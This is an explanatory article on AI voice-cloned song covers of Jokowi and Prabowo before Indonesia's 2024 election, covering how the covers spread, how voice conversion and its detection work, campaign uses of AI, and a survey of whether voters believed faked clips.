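# AI voice covers of Jokowi and Prabowo before Indonesia's 2024 election

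## The songs of 2023 and how the public received them

In the spring of 2023, Indonesians began sharing pop songs that seemed to be sung by their president, Joko Widodo, known as Jokowi. Internet users had made them by replacing the singer's voice in existing recordings with an AI copy of Jokowi's. A presidential election was less than a year away, and by early June journalists and academics were asking whether the same tools could be used to fake a politician's statements.

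Jokowi could not run again because he had won in 2014 and 2019, and the constitution limits presidents to two terms. Prabowo Subianto, a former special forces commander who had lost to him both times, had become his defence minister and was running again. In October 2023 Prabowo chose Jokowi's son Gibran Rakabuming Raka, the mayor of Surakarta, as his running mate. Citizen Digital's *How Generative AI is transforming Indonesia's election* (2024) treats this as giving the ticket the president's implicit backing. Prabowo won the election on 14 February 2024, which Muhtadi and Wihardja (2024) describe as one of the world's biggest one-day elections.

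Jokowi's voice was the most imitated of 2023. He was not on the ballot, but he was still popular. Global Voices' *Indonesian presidential winner charms youth vote with dances, TikTok, and cats* (2024) puts his approval rating at 76 percent in December 2023, and voters aged 17 to 40 at 52 percent of the electorate. Many of those younger voters used TikTok. The app had 125 million users in Indonesia, according to Arab News' *Dance moves and deepfakes* (2024), and it ranked second only to television as a source of political information in a January 2024 survey by the pollster Indikator Politik Indonesia.

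An AI cover is a recording of an existing song in which an AI copy of someone else's voice replaces the singer's. It is made by voice cloning, in which a model trained on or prompted with recordings of a person produces new audio in that person's voice. A deepfake is realistic audio, image or video, made or altered with AI, that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. An AI cover in a real president's voice can therefore be a deepfake, even if nobody means it to deceive.

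### "Asmalibrasi" and the covers that followed

AI song covers were popular internationally. Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet jokes, opened its entry *AI Song Covers* (2023) on 27 April 2023 and dates their mass popularity on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram to early that year. Examples included the Beach Boys in Paul McCartney's voice and Radiohead in Kurt Cobain's. Feffer and Lipton (2023) attribute the sudden rise of such "musical deepfakes" largely to how easy they had become to make, control and share. Generating a complete song with AI was still hard, but a cover avoided that difficulty because the song already existed.

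On 28 April 2023, the Twitter account anjimeNation posted an AI cover of "Asmalibrasi", a hit by the Semarang band Soegi Bornean, in Jokowi's voice. *Jokowi deepfakes?* (Harish, 2023), published in The Jakarta Post, reported that the post drew more than 5 million views, 10,000 retweets and 37,000 likes within six weeks. The cover also spread on TikTok, where it received more than 188,000 likes and 5,000 comments.

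Those are large numbers for a joke, but they don't show exactly how many people heard it. Twitter counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, and one person can account for several, so the 5 million views came from fewer than 5 million people, some of whom surely scrolled past. The TikTok likes come to about one for every 665 of the app's Indonesian users, though likes always understate an audience. The figures suggest that the cover reached well beyond the people who make such things, but they don't show how many listeners were of voting age or what they thought they were hearing.

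At least one person who shared a copy did not try to pass the song off as real. Harish's report included a TikTok post tagged #aicover, whose caption answers another user with, roughly, "here you go, bro". The poster was apparently filling a request. However, such a tag informs only people who read it, and it can easily be lost when someone downloads the clip and posts it elsewhere.

By early June YouTube held dozens of AI covers in Jokowi's voice. The Star's *Jokowi deepfakes?*, a Malaysian reprint of Harish's article, mentions "Cupid", by the South Korean group Fifty Fifty, and "Seventeen", by the Jakarta idol group JKT48. Another Twitter user altered a video of the British band Arctic Monkeys, replacing the face of its singer, Alex Turner, with Jokowi's and changing the voice to match. This clip seems to have been less famous than "Asmalibrasi", but it is more relevant to concerns about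 elections because it combined a fake face with a fake voice, which is most of what someone would need to forge a televised speech. Few Indonesians can have thought the clip was real, since it showed their president singing in a British rock band.

### What listeners made of them

Harish quotes the reaction of only one listener, Aditya Ilyas Saputra, who was not a typical one because he was the lead guitarist of Soegi Bornean. He was amused. The entertainment site Insertlive quoted him as surprised, "thinking that Pak Jokowi was actually singing the song" (Pak is a respectful form of address), until he found out that AI had produced it.

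Aditya, a professional musician who knew the song intimately, thought the president had sung it. Harish's wording doesn't make clear whether the recording fooled him or he had only heard that the president had covered his band's song. If he had only heard about the cover, his mistake is evidence that the idea was believable, but not much evidence of how good the copy was.

It was believable that Jokowi had recorded a song for fun, because he had already shown a taste for pop music in public. In February 2023 he went to a concert by the rock band Dewa 19 in Medan, and a video shot from the stage by the band's keyboard player showed him singing along to its hits while the first lady danced. The Jakarta Post's *Jokowi joins crowd to see rock band Dewa 19 in Medan* (2023) reported this ten weeks before the fake recording of him singing "Asmalibrasi" appeared.

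There is less evidence of how everyone else reacted. Harish gives the number of comments under the TikTok version but quotes none of them. A week later, Suhenda (2023), in *KPU won't regulate AI campaigning, leaving voters to tell between facts, lies*, called the Jokowi covers "light-hearted" and put their audience in the millions. "Light-hearted" is a reporter's description, and listeners may have disagreed, but it is probably right. Nobody Harish quoted objected to the songs themselves; the worry was about what might come after them.

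Songwriters arguably had more reason to complain than voters did. In *Perlindungan Hukum Hak Cipta Atas Cover Lagu Menggunakan Deepfake Voice*, a study of Indonesian copyright law, Sari and Sulistiyono (2024) note that covers with cloned voices appear across digital platforms and that many uploaders earn advertising money from them without asking the song's author. They argue that the law should treat the AI as a tool and hold its operator responsible. They also argue that anyone who publishes such a cover for profit needs a licence, and that an uploader who leaves out the author's name may also violate the author's moral rights. They do not discuss the Jokowi covers, and Soegi Bornean's guitarist, at least, responded with good humour.

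The evidence for Prabowo covers in 2023 is much thinner than for Jokowi covers. No Prabowo cover from that year with a known title, uploader and date has come to light. The evidence that such videos exist is Prabowo's own word as president. ANTARA's *President Prabowo flags risks of AI-generated content* (2026) reported his remark that he had found videos online in which he sang with a polished voice, although he cannot sing. He gave no dates, so the videos could come from the election campaign or from any time in the following two years. They may also not be AI covers in the strict sense, made from an existing song as "Asmalibrasi" was, because by 2026 Indonesians were also using AI to produce entire songs about politicians. One version of such a song, a tribute to the energy minister Bahlil Lahadalia, passed 30 million views, according to Asia News Network's *Indonesia's latest AI-generated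 earworm is an ode to its energy minister*.

### The warnings of June 2023

On 5 June 2023, The Jakarta Post asked Wisnu Jatmiko, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Indonesia, about the election. The Star also carried his comments. Wisnu said that convincing fakes had once required a film studio's budget, citing the 2019 remake of *The Lion King*, but that anyone could now download DeepFaceLab, a free program that swaps faces in videos. He added that edited photographs had caused an uproar in earlier elections, and that people had regarded video as the most authentic evidence. If people can fake video too, viewers can no longer rely on it to check photographs.

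The argument about trust seems stronger than the one about cost. DeepFaceLab works on faces, so it is relevant to the Arctic Monkeys clip but hardly to "Asmalibrasi", which relied on copying a voice. *The Lion King* used computer animation, which is different from copying a living person. Still, the dozens of covers on YouTube, made without a studio's backing, suggest that the general claim about cost holds for voices too.

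The warning drew on memories of the previous election. Kominfo, the Ministry of Communication and Information, had counted 175 hoaxes in January 2019, 501 in April, the month of the vote, and 280 in September. Many of the hoaxes in that campaign targeted Jokowi, describing him as ethnic Chinese, a communist or an enemy of Islam. The monthly totals depend on how hard the ministry looked and what it chose to call a hoax, so the near-tripling from January to April is a rough guide at best. Still, all these hoaxes appeared before cheap voice cloning existed. Hoax-makers already had enough tools, and a new one would help them only if it made a lie more persuasive or quicker to produce than a doctored photograph or a line of text.

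In July, the Singapore research institute ISEAS (2023) held a webinar on AI and the coming campaign. Khoirunnisa Nur Agustyati, of the Indonesian election watchdog Perludem, said that in 2014 hoaxes had appeared only on election day, but that in 2019 they had circulated throughout the process and fed the distrust seen in the riots after the results. She had also noticed that official corrections did little good once a hoax was on social media, so she wanted voters to hear about likely falsehoods in advance. Ismail Fahmi, the other speaker, worried more that people with little understanding of AI could use it to produce large amounts of poor content and fake conversations in support of a candidate.

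Similar concerns existed outside Indonesia. Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, had told a US Senate panel in May that he was nervous about AI and elections, and Suhenda cited him alongside the songs. Indonesia's General Elections Commission (KPU) considered the technology outside its remit.

### From a song to a speech

Malicious deepfakes of Indonesian politicians appeared before the joke songs, although the June reports moved from the songs to the election as if one led naturally to the other. In July 2022, nine months before "Asmalibrasi", a deepfake video showed Anies Baswedan, a former governor of Jakarta who was preparing to run for president, supporting a charity worker accused of embezzlement. The Star describes the video as an apparent attempt to discredit him. The songs made the technique familiar to millions of people who had perhaps never seen the Anies video.

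The covers are also decent evidence of what the technology could do. By April 2023 an ordinary account could publish a recognisable copy of the president's voice and reach an audience of millions. Going from a cover to a false statement is a fairly small technical step. Lilik Mardjianto, a journalism lecturer interviewed for The Conversation's *Deepfakes and disinformation swirl ahead of Indonesian election*, observed that a few of the campaign's deepfakes used genuine footage and altered only the voice, which is close to what the maker of an AI cover does to a song. A cover is easier to make, however, because the original singer supplies the phrasing and the instruments probably hide flaws that a listener would notice in plain speech.

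The songs are much weaker evidence of what people believed. People share a joke because it is funny, and they could "like" Jokowi singing "Asmalibrasi" without being deceived, so its 5 million views do not show how many people would accept a forged announcement. Someone who thinks the president has recorded a love song also has no reason to check, and does no harm by being mistaken. If he seemed to abandon a candidate in a recording, rivals and reporters would have every reason to check it within hours, although Khoirunnisa's experience of 2019 suggests that their correction might not reach as many people as the recording.

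A cover also takes its words from a song, whereas a forger has to write something the politician might plausibly say. Usman Kansong, a director general at Kominfo, thought Indonesian deepfakes tended to fail at this. In GovInsider's *Indonesian government encourages ethical AI to tackle deepfakes*, he said that the voice is similar but "what is talked about does not match the character ...". If listeners do notice that mismatch, crude forgeries are less dangerous than they sound, and careful ones are more dangerous.

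Some people evidently believe even implausible fakes. In October 2023 a video of Jokowi apparently giving a speech in fluent Mandarin went viral, and Kominfo declared it misleading, as Tempo reported in *Kominfo Ministry Asserts Jokowi's Speech in Chinese Produced by Deepfake* (2023). The claim was a good deal stranger than a president singing pop, yet Zahro, Fadhilah and colleagues (2024), in *Dampak Penyalahgunaan Deepfake dalam Memanipulasi Visual*, found commenters who believed that Jokowi could speak the language. They found the same under a video of Prabowo speaking Arabic. Their evidence is a tendency in the comments, which come from the people most moved to write, and they did not measure what share of viewers believed the videos.

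The songs may also have done some good. A voter who has laughed at Jokowi's "Cupid" knows that a computer can copy his voice, and may be slower to trust the next surprising recording. But knowing this could also make that voter doubt a genuine one. Zahro and colleagues cite earlier research on the danger that people come to regard everything as deception, and Wisnu had a similar fear about video. The view counts and likes are equally consistent with either effect. To tell the two apart, someone would have had to play real and forged speeches to people who knew the songs and people who did not, and compare what each group believed.

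## How a politician's voice is made to sing

An AI cover combines a real singer's performance with the sound of a politician's voice, taken from recordings of him. The technique is called voice conversion, a kind of voice cloning that changes whose voice is heard in a recording but keeps the words, melody and timing. No source found so far identifies the tool behind the "Asmalibrasi" cover, but its maker probably used one of the free programs popular in 2023, which worked in much the same way.

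### From one voice to another

The first step is to split the finished song into the vocal and the backing track, since only the vocal should change. Collins and Grierson (2024) used a neural network for this when they made Taylor Swift covers of Frank Sinatra, Queen and the Sex Pistols for their half-satirical paper *Avoiding an AI-imposed Taylor's Version of all music history*. The split is imperfect, and any guitar left in the vocal track is converted too.

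The software then extracts two kinds of information from the vocal. The first is a set of content features, a long series of numbers describing which speech sounds occur at each moment, with as little trace as possible of who is making them. Developers often borrow this part from speech recognition, because a transcription program has to recognize a word no matter who says it. The features hold more than a transcript would. The popular program so-vits-svc never turns the words into text, and its developers' guide, SvcDevelopTeam's *SoftVC VITS Singing Voice Conversion*, gives this as the reason the original pitch and intonation survive. The second kind of information is the pitch curve, which traces how high the voice is from moment to moment.

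A second network, the decoder, rebuilds the vocal in the target's voice from the content features and the pitch curve. *SongBsAb* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the decoder also needs a description of that voice. Some systems compute one from a few samples, while others need training on many recordings of the person. The maker then mixes the new vocal with the original backing track. Collins and Grierson sometimes added a little reverberation because the converted voice could sound too dry.

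If the two voices have different ranges, the maker also has to move the pitch. The singer of the original "Asmalibrasi" was a woman, Fanny Soegi, whom VOI's *Considered Special, Fanny Soegi The Only Female Singer In Collaboration* describes as Soegi Bornean's former vocalist. Many of her notes would be uncomfortably high for a man. Software shifts pitch in semitones, the steps between neighbouring piano keys. Twelve semitones make an octave, and going up an octave doubles the frequency, so a shift of *n* semitones turns a frequency *f* into

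*f* × 2^(*n*/12)

with *n* negative for a downward shift. Moving a woman's note at 440 Hz (vibrations per second) down 12 semitones gives 440 × 2^(−1) = 220 Hz, which suits a man's voice. Moving it down 7 semitones would give about 294 Hz, but the voice would then be in a different key from the backing track, and the maker would have to shift the instruments as well. A whole octave avoids this because every note keeps its name. The settings behind the Jokowi cover are not public, so the octave is only an illustration.

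Errors in the pitch curve are among the easier flaws to hear. Collins and Grierson found telltale flaws in every vocal they converted, such as notes that jumped by an octave, slides the singer had never sung, and high-frequency noise. Their software followed clear, low male voices such as Sinatra's better than female voices, falsetto or thick harmonies, which suggests that a song by a woman was fairly hard to convert. Researchers have since worked on the harmonies. *Poly-SVC* (2026) describes a conversion system whose developers used 70 hours of singing extracted from finished songs.

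### Why a president is an easy target

Feffer, Lipton and Donahue write in *DeepDrake ft. BTS-GAN and TayloRVC* that modelling a singing voice takes only minutes of recordings. A president's speeches provide far more than that. They are public and long, usually only one person is talking, and broadcasters record many of them with good microphones. By 2026, widely available systems could clone a voice from a few seconds of audio, according to Gris, Casanova and colleagues (2026) in *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences*.

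Chen, Zhang and colleagues point out that singing varies more than speech in pitch, expression and the length of sounds. Speeches contain hardly any singing, so a model trained on a politician's speeches has few examples of his voice on a long high note. This is probably less of a handicap because most listeners don't know what Jokowi sounds like on such a note and have little to compare the result with.

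The cover can be convincing as a song because voice conversion keeps the performance in Fanny Soegi's recording, including when each word begins, how the melody moves and where the voice softens. Text-to-speech, the other main way to clone a voice, starts from written words. The user may also be able to specify the notes, but the model has to generate the rest of the performance, including the timing and the feeling. Feffer and colleagues describe the difference as one of control, with the user steering voice conversion by singing and text-to-speech by writing lyrics.

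Conversion has less of an advantage for plain speech. Gris and colleagues cloned the voices of 40 members of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, using five text-to-speech systems and five conversion systems. Text-to-speech generally scored better on automatic measures of quality and intelligibility. A transcription program typically got 2.6 to 4.3 percent of the words wrong in the text-to-speech recordings, depending on the system, and 6.2 to 19.6 percent in the converted ones. A forger who wants to fake a politician's spoken announcement may therefore get better results by typing the text than by recording it and converting the voice.

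### Who could make a cover in 2023

Much of the early activity took place on AI Hub, a server on the chat platform Discord where hobbyists shared voice models. On 31 May 2023, Feffer and colleagues recorded the title, date and tags of every post in its voice-models channel. They found models of nearly 400 artists, and more than 100 new model posts a week in the first four weeks of May. Michael Jackson alone had ten models. These figures don't show how many songs people made with the models.

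The study was about musicians, so it doesn't show how many models of politicians were on the server. Bird and Lotfi (2023), in *Real-Time Detection of AI-Generated Speech for DeepFake Voice Conversion*, used AI Hub's search function to find ready-made models of Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Barack Obama. Neither paper mentions a model of Jokowi.

Feffer and colleagues thought that making a convincing musical deepfake still took some technical and musical skill, so the people doing it would mostly be those who already produced music at home. This seems right for original songs, but a joke cover needs no new lyrics or backing track, and the software was getting easier to use. According to the *SoftVC VITS Singing Voice Conversion Fork documentation*, a version of so-vits-svc with a much improved interface first came out on 17 March 2023, six weeks before the "Asmalibrasi" cover.

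GitHub's *AI-Song-Cover-RVC* page offers a free tool that puts all the steps in one place, with video tutorials in Indonesian. Ecosyste.ms' *AI-Song-Cover-RVC* entry dates the code repository to 6 May 2023, eight days after the "Asmalibrasi" cover. The tool therefore probably had no part in that cover, but it could have helped people make some of the dozens of Jokowi covers that were on YouTube by early June. By January 2025, 987 GitHub users had starred the repository, which is roughly like bookmarking it. The stars indicate interest but are weak evidence of how many covers people made with the tool or whose voices they used.

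According to SvcDevelopTeam's guide, so-vits-svc was intended to make anime characters sing, and anything involving real people departs from that intention. The program's terms prohibit political use and require people who post videos to name the source of the original vocal. The documentation of OpenVINO, a toolkit for running AI models, repeats the notice about real people and demonstrates the program with a cartoon pony's voice.

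The notice had little practical force, because the program runs offline and its developers acknowledge that they cannot know what people do with it. One developer, writing as arcadiaaaaa, posted a complaint titled *Legal issue(s)* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, accusing an application there of violating the clause that bans illegal, religious and political activities.

### Telling a converted voice from a real one

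In an early study of detection, Bird and Lotfi took 62 minutes of speeches by eight public figures, including three US presidents, and converted each speech into the voices of the other seven. They measured 26 acoustic features in every second of audio and trained 208 classifiers to separate real speech from fake. The best was right 99.3 percent of the time.

That test was fairly easy because one conversion program had made all the fakes. The one-second pieces also came from a small set of speeches, so pieces of the same speech could appear in both the training and test data. *Defense Against Synthetic Speech* (2026), a later paper on the same dataset, notes that the dataset's labels allow a harder test, using pairs of voices absent from the training data.

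Newer studies mostly report an equal error rate. A detector scores each recording, and researchers set the threshold so that the percentage of fakes it misses equals the percentage of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. That percentage is the equal error rate. A lower rate is better, and guessing gives 50 percent.

The best detectors of fake singing now work well under favourable conditions. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Fullband-Subband Modeling for High-Resolution SingFake Detection*, tested detectors on real and fake vocals collected online. Their best error rate was 1.58 percent for new singers in the language of the training data. For singing in Persian, which was absent from training, it was 7.45 percent, from a different version of the system. The Persian figure is uncertain because the test had only 327 clips, but it is probably the better guide to how such a detector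 would do on Indonesian songs if it had not trained on any.

Part of the improvement came from keeping high frequencies. Most detectors come from speech research and discard everything above 8,000 Hz, where singing still leaves useful traces. But training on singing may matter less than one would expect. *Alethia* (Zhu, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a network built from speech also works on singing deepfakes it was not trained on.

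A clip that has passed through social media is harder to judge. Platforms and messaging apps compress audio by discarding detail that listeners barely notice, which can include the traces a detector depends on. In *Which Layer to Trust?*, Hurt and Yang (2026) trained singing detectors on clean recordings and tested them on recordings damaged in various ways. The results for one detector are below. A lower bitrate means heavier compression, and Opus is a format common in internet calls and voice messages.

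| Test recordings | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Clean | 7.5% |
| MP3 at 128 kbit/s | 7.6% |
| Opus at 32 kbit/s | 9.1% |
| MP3 at 32 kbit/s | 10.6% |
| Opus at 12 kbit/s | 13.7% |
| Light background noise | 15.7% |
| Room reverberation | 19.5% |

Ordinary MP3 compression did almost no harm, but heavy compression nearly doubled the errors. Noise and echo, which a clip can pick up when someone films a phone playing it, were worse. Hurt and Yang tested each kind of damage separately, but a widely shared recording may have several. The table also slightly overstates performance because it shows the layer of the network that did best on the clean test. The layer a developer would have chosen beforehand did 2.3 percentage points worse on clean audio.

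*Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that neural codecs, a newer type of compression that rebuilds sound with a neural network, hurt the detection of fake speech far more than formats such as MP3 do. One reason is that many voice generators contain the same kind of codec, so a genuine recording compressed with a neural codec can carry traces similar to those in fake speech.

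The most discouraging results are for politicians' speech. When Gris and colleagues tested three established detectors on their Brazilian recordings, the best had an equal error rate of 33.8 percent, although all three had rates of around 1 percent on a standard benchmark. At its normal setting, the best detector flagged 42 percent of the genuine speeches as fake and missed a quarter of the forgeries. The test included recordings with only a few altered words, which are especially hard to catch. Even so, an election official could hardly rely on a tool that rejects so many authentic speeches.

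People are not reliable judges either. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgments of English speech from 1,768 players of an online listening game. The players recognised 71.2 percent of the fakes but only 64.1 percent of the real clips. In a similar study in 2021, listeners had recognised 72.9 percent of the fakes and 72.7 percent of the real clips. The change is in the direction Wisnu feared for video, towards more suspicion of genuine recordings. A machine detector got 94.5 percent right in the same game, but the Brazilian results show how far such a score can fall on unfamiliar material.

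### Protecting a voice in advance

To disrupt voice conversion, Chen, Zhang and colleagues add a faint disturbance to a vocal before its release and use the backing track to help hide it from listeners. If someone uses the song as a voice sample in a conversion program, the output no longer sounds like the singer, and if they use it as the performance to convert, the lyrics become unintelligible. In tests on five conversion models, this cut the success rate by more than 97 percent.

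Soegi Bornean could in principle have added a disturbance to "Asmalibrasi" before releasing it, so that the words of any AI cover came out garbled. This would probably have helped Jokowi less, because he had been speaking in public for years and nobody can add a disturbance to recordings that other people already hold.

Watermarking has the generator hide a signal in everything it produces. *A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech* (2025) tests watermarks alongside ordinary detectors and argues that both have to withstand noise, compression and deliberate tampering. Watermarking also depends on the cooperation of whoever runs the generator, and a person using open-source software at home can leave the watermark out.

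A politician may care more about whether a recording uses his voice than whether it is synthetic. *Not All Deepfakes Are Created Equal* (2025) proposes a system that recognises a singer in both genuine and fake recordings. It first filters out poor fakes, on the grounds that a realistic copy does more harm than one in which the singer is unrecognisable. This is reasonable for protecting musicians, but less so for politicians, because some commenters believed even the video of Jokowi speaking fluent Mandarin.

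## What the campaigns did, and whether voters believed faked voices

The 2023 covers reached millions of people, but politicians seem not to have commented on them. The Star's article about the covers quotes nobody from the palace or a campaign. Searches in English and Indonesian have found no statement about the songs from Jokowi's office, Prabowo's team or his rivals before the vote. Tempo's *Jokowi* (2023) reported that in September 2023 the president told an audience at an agricultural institute in Bogor not to be afraid of AI, but he was talking about using technology to solve problems such as food shortages.

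There is also no good evidence that a campaign made or promoted an AI cover. The only source found for this claim is a short conference paper, *Analysis of The Use of AI In The Prabowo-Gibran Campaign* (Aji and Safitri, 2025), which mentions voice cloning that made Prabowo "sing a children's song" and calls it a planned attempt to get close to voters. The paper doesn't name the song or the uploader and cites no source for the song. The description may be based on a real video, but an unidentified clip can't show who was behind it.

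Prabowo's earliest remarks found so far date from 18 October 2025, well after he had won. He told graduates in Bandung that fake videos had made him look like a good singer. VOI's *When Prabowo Alludes To ChatGPT And YouTube* and ANTARA (2025) both report that he spoke as a victim of manipulation. Neither gives the date the videos appeared.

The campaigns probably had little need for cloned singing voices, because real singers were available. Prabowo's supporters had "Oke Gas" by Richard Jersey, and the other two candidates had their own songs.

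### Cartoons, chatbots and hand-drawn posters

All three candidates wanted to seem fun to young voters. RSIS (2024), a Singapore school of international studies, noted that Anies Baswedan courted K-pop fans, Prabowo presented himself as gemoy (cute and cuddly), and Ganjar Pranowo used a penguin meme. They differed more in how they used AI.

Prabowo's campaign used generative AI most visibly. Artists used the image generator Midjourney to turn the 72-year-old former general into a chubby-cheeked cartoon that made Korean-style finger hearts and cradled his cat. Citizen Digital reported that the cartoon appeared on billboards, sweatshirts and stickers, although Midjourney's guidelines barred political campaigning. The campaign also let supporters generate pictures of themselves with Prabowo and Gibran. *AI and Political Campaigns in the Indonesian Presidential Election 2024* (Prawira, Asy'ari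 and Alawi, 2026) reports that this selfie tool drew 2.5 million interactions within 40 days. A separate platform supplied AI-made campaign material to volunteers, including 15,000 who worked online.

In November 2023 the Prabowo-Gibran ticket ran a television advertisement promising free milk for schoolchildren. Activists complained to the Election Supervisory Agency (Bawaslu) that it used child actors, which the election commission's rules prohibited. Budisatrio Djiwandono, a campaign spokesman and Prabowo's nephew, said the team had hired no children and had used AI to generate the ones on screen from text. Asia News Network's *Prabowo-Gibran team says AI characters used in campaign ad* (2023) quotes him as saying he understood why "some people mistook them for real characters".

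Ganjar and his running mate, Mahfud MD, concentrated on chatbots. Their Ganjar Twin AI used his speeches, media statements and biographies to answer questions in roughly his manner. The team also used AI pictures of him in fashionable clothes, and a dashboard that tracked social media and suggested talking points. Prabowo's side had launched its own chatbot in December but took it down after it gave Pancasila, Indonesia's state ideology, seven principles instead of five.

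Anies and his running mate, Muhaimin Iskandar, refused to use AI images. Their spokesman, Angga Putra Fidrian, told Rayda (2024), in *Indonesia Elections 2024*, that Anies preferred real conversations and wanted the public to see him as he was. But in January 2024 the campaign launched a WhatsApp chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology and answered questions about his policies, so Prawira and colleagues go too far when they describe the refusal as a rejection of generative AI altogether. Waty, Ihsan and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Digital Imaginary Contens in the 2024 Presidential Election*, are more accurate. They list the chatbot but found no AI images in the pair's social media. All three campaign teams told Rayda that they used AI to map their target voters.

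Avoiding AI pictures won Anies some goodwill. Artists and their sympathisers on X posted under the hashtag #TolakGambarAI ("reject AI images"), arguing that image generators exploited artists' work without permission. They called Prabowo's pictures ugly and disrespectful to illustrators. Others defended the technology, and some said artists who objected should keep their work offline. Ganjar changed course, and his team bought an illustration of him and Mahfud with a penguin and put it on a billboard in Yogyakarta. He wrote on X that AI images were good but handmade ones felt more alive.

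Prawira and colleagues found much less hostility to Ganjar's chatbot than to AI pictures. They interviewed fewer than twenty people and favoured posts with more than 500 interactions, so their study is better evidence of what people argued about than of how many voters cared. Some of the critics may already have opposed Prabowo. He won by a landslide despite the objections.

Nobody could mistake the gemoy cartoons of Prabowo for photographs, so any effect they had came from making him likeable. A cloned voice can do that too, but it can also persuade people that he said something he didn't. None of the tools the three presidential teams are known to have used copied a candidate's voice. The faked speech came from anonymous accounts and, in one case, a party allied with Prabowo.

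### The faked speeches

In November 2023, a month after the fake of Jokowi speaking Mandarin, videos showed Prabowo and Anies each speaking fluent Arabic, a language neither of them knows. Muhtadi and Wihardja (2024), in *Deepfakes and Selective Belief*, trace the Prabowo video to a speech he gave in Indonesian at the defence ministry that month. Kominfo had listed the video as a hoax by 9 November, so someone made it within days of the speech.

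The available accounts don't identify who first posted either video. Context, a news site, reported that the videos spread on TikTok without a label saying AI had made them. Both were flattering. Fluent Arabic suggests religious learning in a country where most voters are Muslim. Rayda wrote, without giving figures, that many supporters of each man came to see him as a multilingual intellectual with strong Islamic credentials.

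The recording that hurt Anies was a video that appeared in late January 2024, about three weeks before the vote. In it, a voice supposedly belonging to Surya Paloh, chairman of the NasDem party and one of Anies's main backers, scolded Anies for his poor position in the polls. A second voice, supposedly Anies's, pleaded that he had done his best and worked hard in the debates. Muhtadi and Wihardja think the aim was to make Anies look like Paloh's puppet. Again, the original poster is unknown, and none of the accounts mentions a label.

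Experts who listened to the audio thought the voices were close but the wording, pronunciation and phrasing were unnatural. Anies responded quickly, telling supporters at a rally in Yogyakarta on 23 January to be critical because AI could now generate sound and pictures that seemed real. This was sensible, though a politician caught in a genuine recording could say the same.

The third fake had a known author, the Golkar party, whose deputy chairman, Erwin Aksa, posted it on the first weekend of January. In the video, Suharto, the authoritarian president who established the party's political dominance and died in 2008, asked Indonesians to vote for Golkar's candidates. BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign* reported that it had at least 4.5 million views. Golkar official Dara Nasution said the party had made the voice with software from the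 American company ElevenLabs and some of the party's own technology. She called the clips "positive messages".

According to Citizen Digital, Golkar labelled the Suharto clips as AI-generated. They were meant to help the party's legislative candidates, but Prabowo could also benefit, since Golkar backed him and he had once been Suharto's son-in-law. The AI-generated Suharto also praised Jokowi, the father of Prabowo's running mate. Some viewers on X were disgusted that a party had put words in a dead man's mouth, an objection that disclosing the use of AI does not address.

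These were the best-known cases, and there is little sign of many others. In a Reuters report that Citizen Digital carried in February, three election watchers said they had not seen AI used to spread false information at scale. Aribowo Sasmito of the fact-checking organisation Mafindo thought disinformation in general had been more limited than in 2019.

### What the voter survey found

The best evidence of what voters believed comes from a survey by ISEAS and the pollster Lembaga Survei Indonesia (LSI). Interviewers questioned 2,020 eligible voters face to face across 34 provinces, first on 17–27 November 2023 and again on 2–9 February 2024, just before the vote. They reached 1,919 people in both rounds.

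In the second round, interviewers played the Paloh recording and the video of Prabowo speaking Arabic to everyone. They asked whether the person had come across each clip before and whether the event had really taken place. Muhtadi and Wihardja report these answers:

| | Paloh scolding Anies | Prabowo speaking Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen or heard it before | 23.2% | 18.6% |
| Believed it really happened | 17.6% | 28.2% |
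| Doubtful | 68.4% | 60.4% |
| Don't know or no answer | 14.0% | 11.4% |

If the sample represents the electorate of about 205 million, the Paloh recording had reached about 48 million voters and the Arabic speech 38 million. Some of those voters may have heard the clips in news reports that exposed them as fakes. The belief figures cover all participants, including the majority who were hearing the clips for the first time.

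More people believed the Arabic speech even though fewer had come across it. One possible reason is that Anies and the press had publicly disputed the Paloh recording only days before the interviews. Another is that listeners could judge whether two politicians would talk to each other that way in Indonesian, while most probably couldn't tell good Arabic from bad. The Arabic speech was also pleasant to believe and accused nobody.

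Muhtadi and Wihardja tested whether belief in the clips followed political loyalty. In each round, people rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for each ticket. The researchers used the November ratings to predict the February answers, holding age, gender, income, education and religion constant, and reported the results as odds ratios. If *p* is the probability that someone believes a clip, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each extra point of support multiplies those odds by the odds ratio. A hypothetical ratio of 0.95 would compound over ten points to 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60, so the odds for a candidate's firmest supporters would be 40 percent lower than for people who ruled him out.

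People who leaned towards Anies were less likely to believe that Paloh had scolded him, a result that was statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level. Those who leaned towards Anies or Ganjar also seemed less likely to believe that Prabowo had given the Arabic speech, but only at the 85 percent level, which is weak evidence. Prabowo's supporters were no more likely than others to believe it. People leaning towards Ganjar were less likely to have come across the Arabic speech beforehand, which was the only significant result about who had already seen the clips.

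Two of the twelve results were significant, compared with about 0.6 expected by chance. The evidence for partisan belief is stronger than this count suggests, because the survey found a similar and clearer pattern for political claims unrelated to AI. For example, Anies's supporters were more likely to believe that nepotism had influenced the court ruling that let Gibran run, and Prabowo's supporters were less likely to. But the pattern for the faked voices is tentative.

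The pattern was stronger with the February ratings. By that measure, Prabowo's supporters were more likely to have seen both clips and to believe the Arabic one, and all the reported results were statistically significant at the 95 percent level. However, people gave those ratings in the same interview as their answers about the clips, so the pattern could arise either because supporters were more inclined to believe a fake or because a fake had made people warm to Prabowo. The November ratings were meant to rule out the second explanation. They do so for the Paloh recording, which did not yet exist, but not entirely for the Arabic speech, which had been circulating for at least a week when the first interviews began.

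People who had finished upper secondary school or university were less likely to believe either clip than people who had not completed primary school. Internet access made people more likely to have seen the clips but had no clear effect on whether they believed them.

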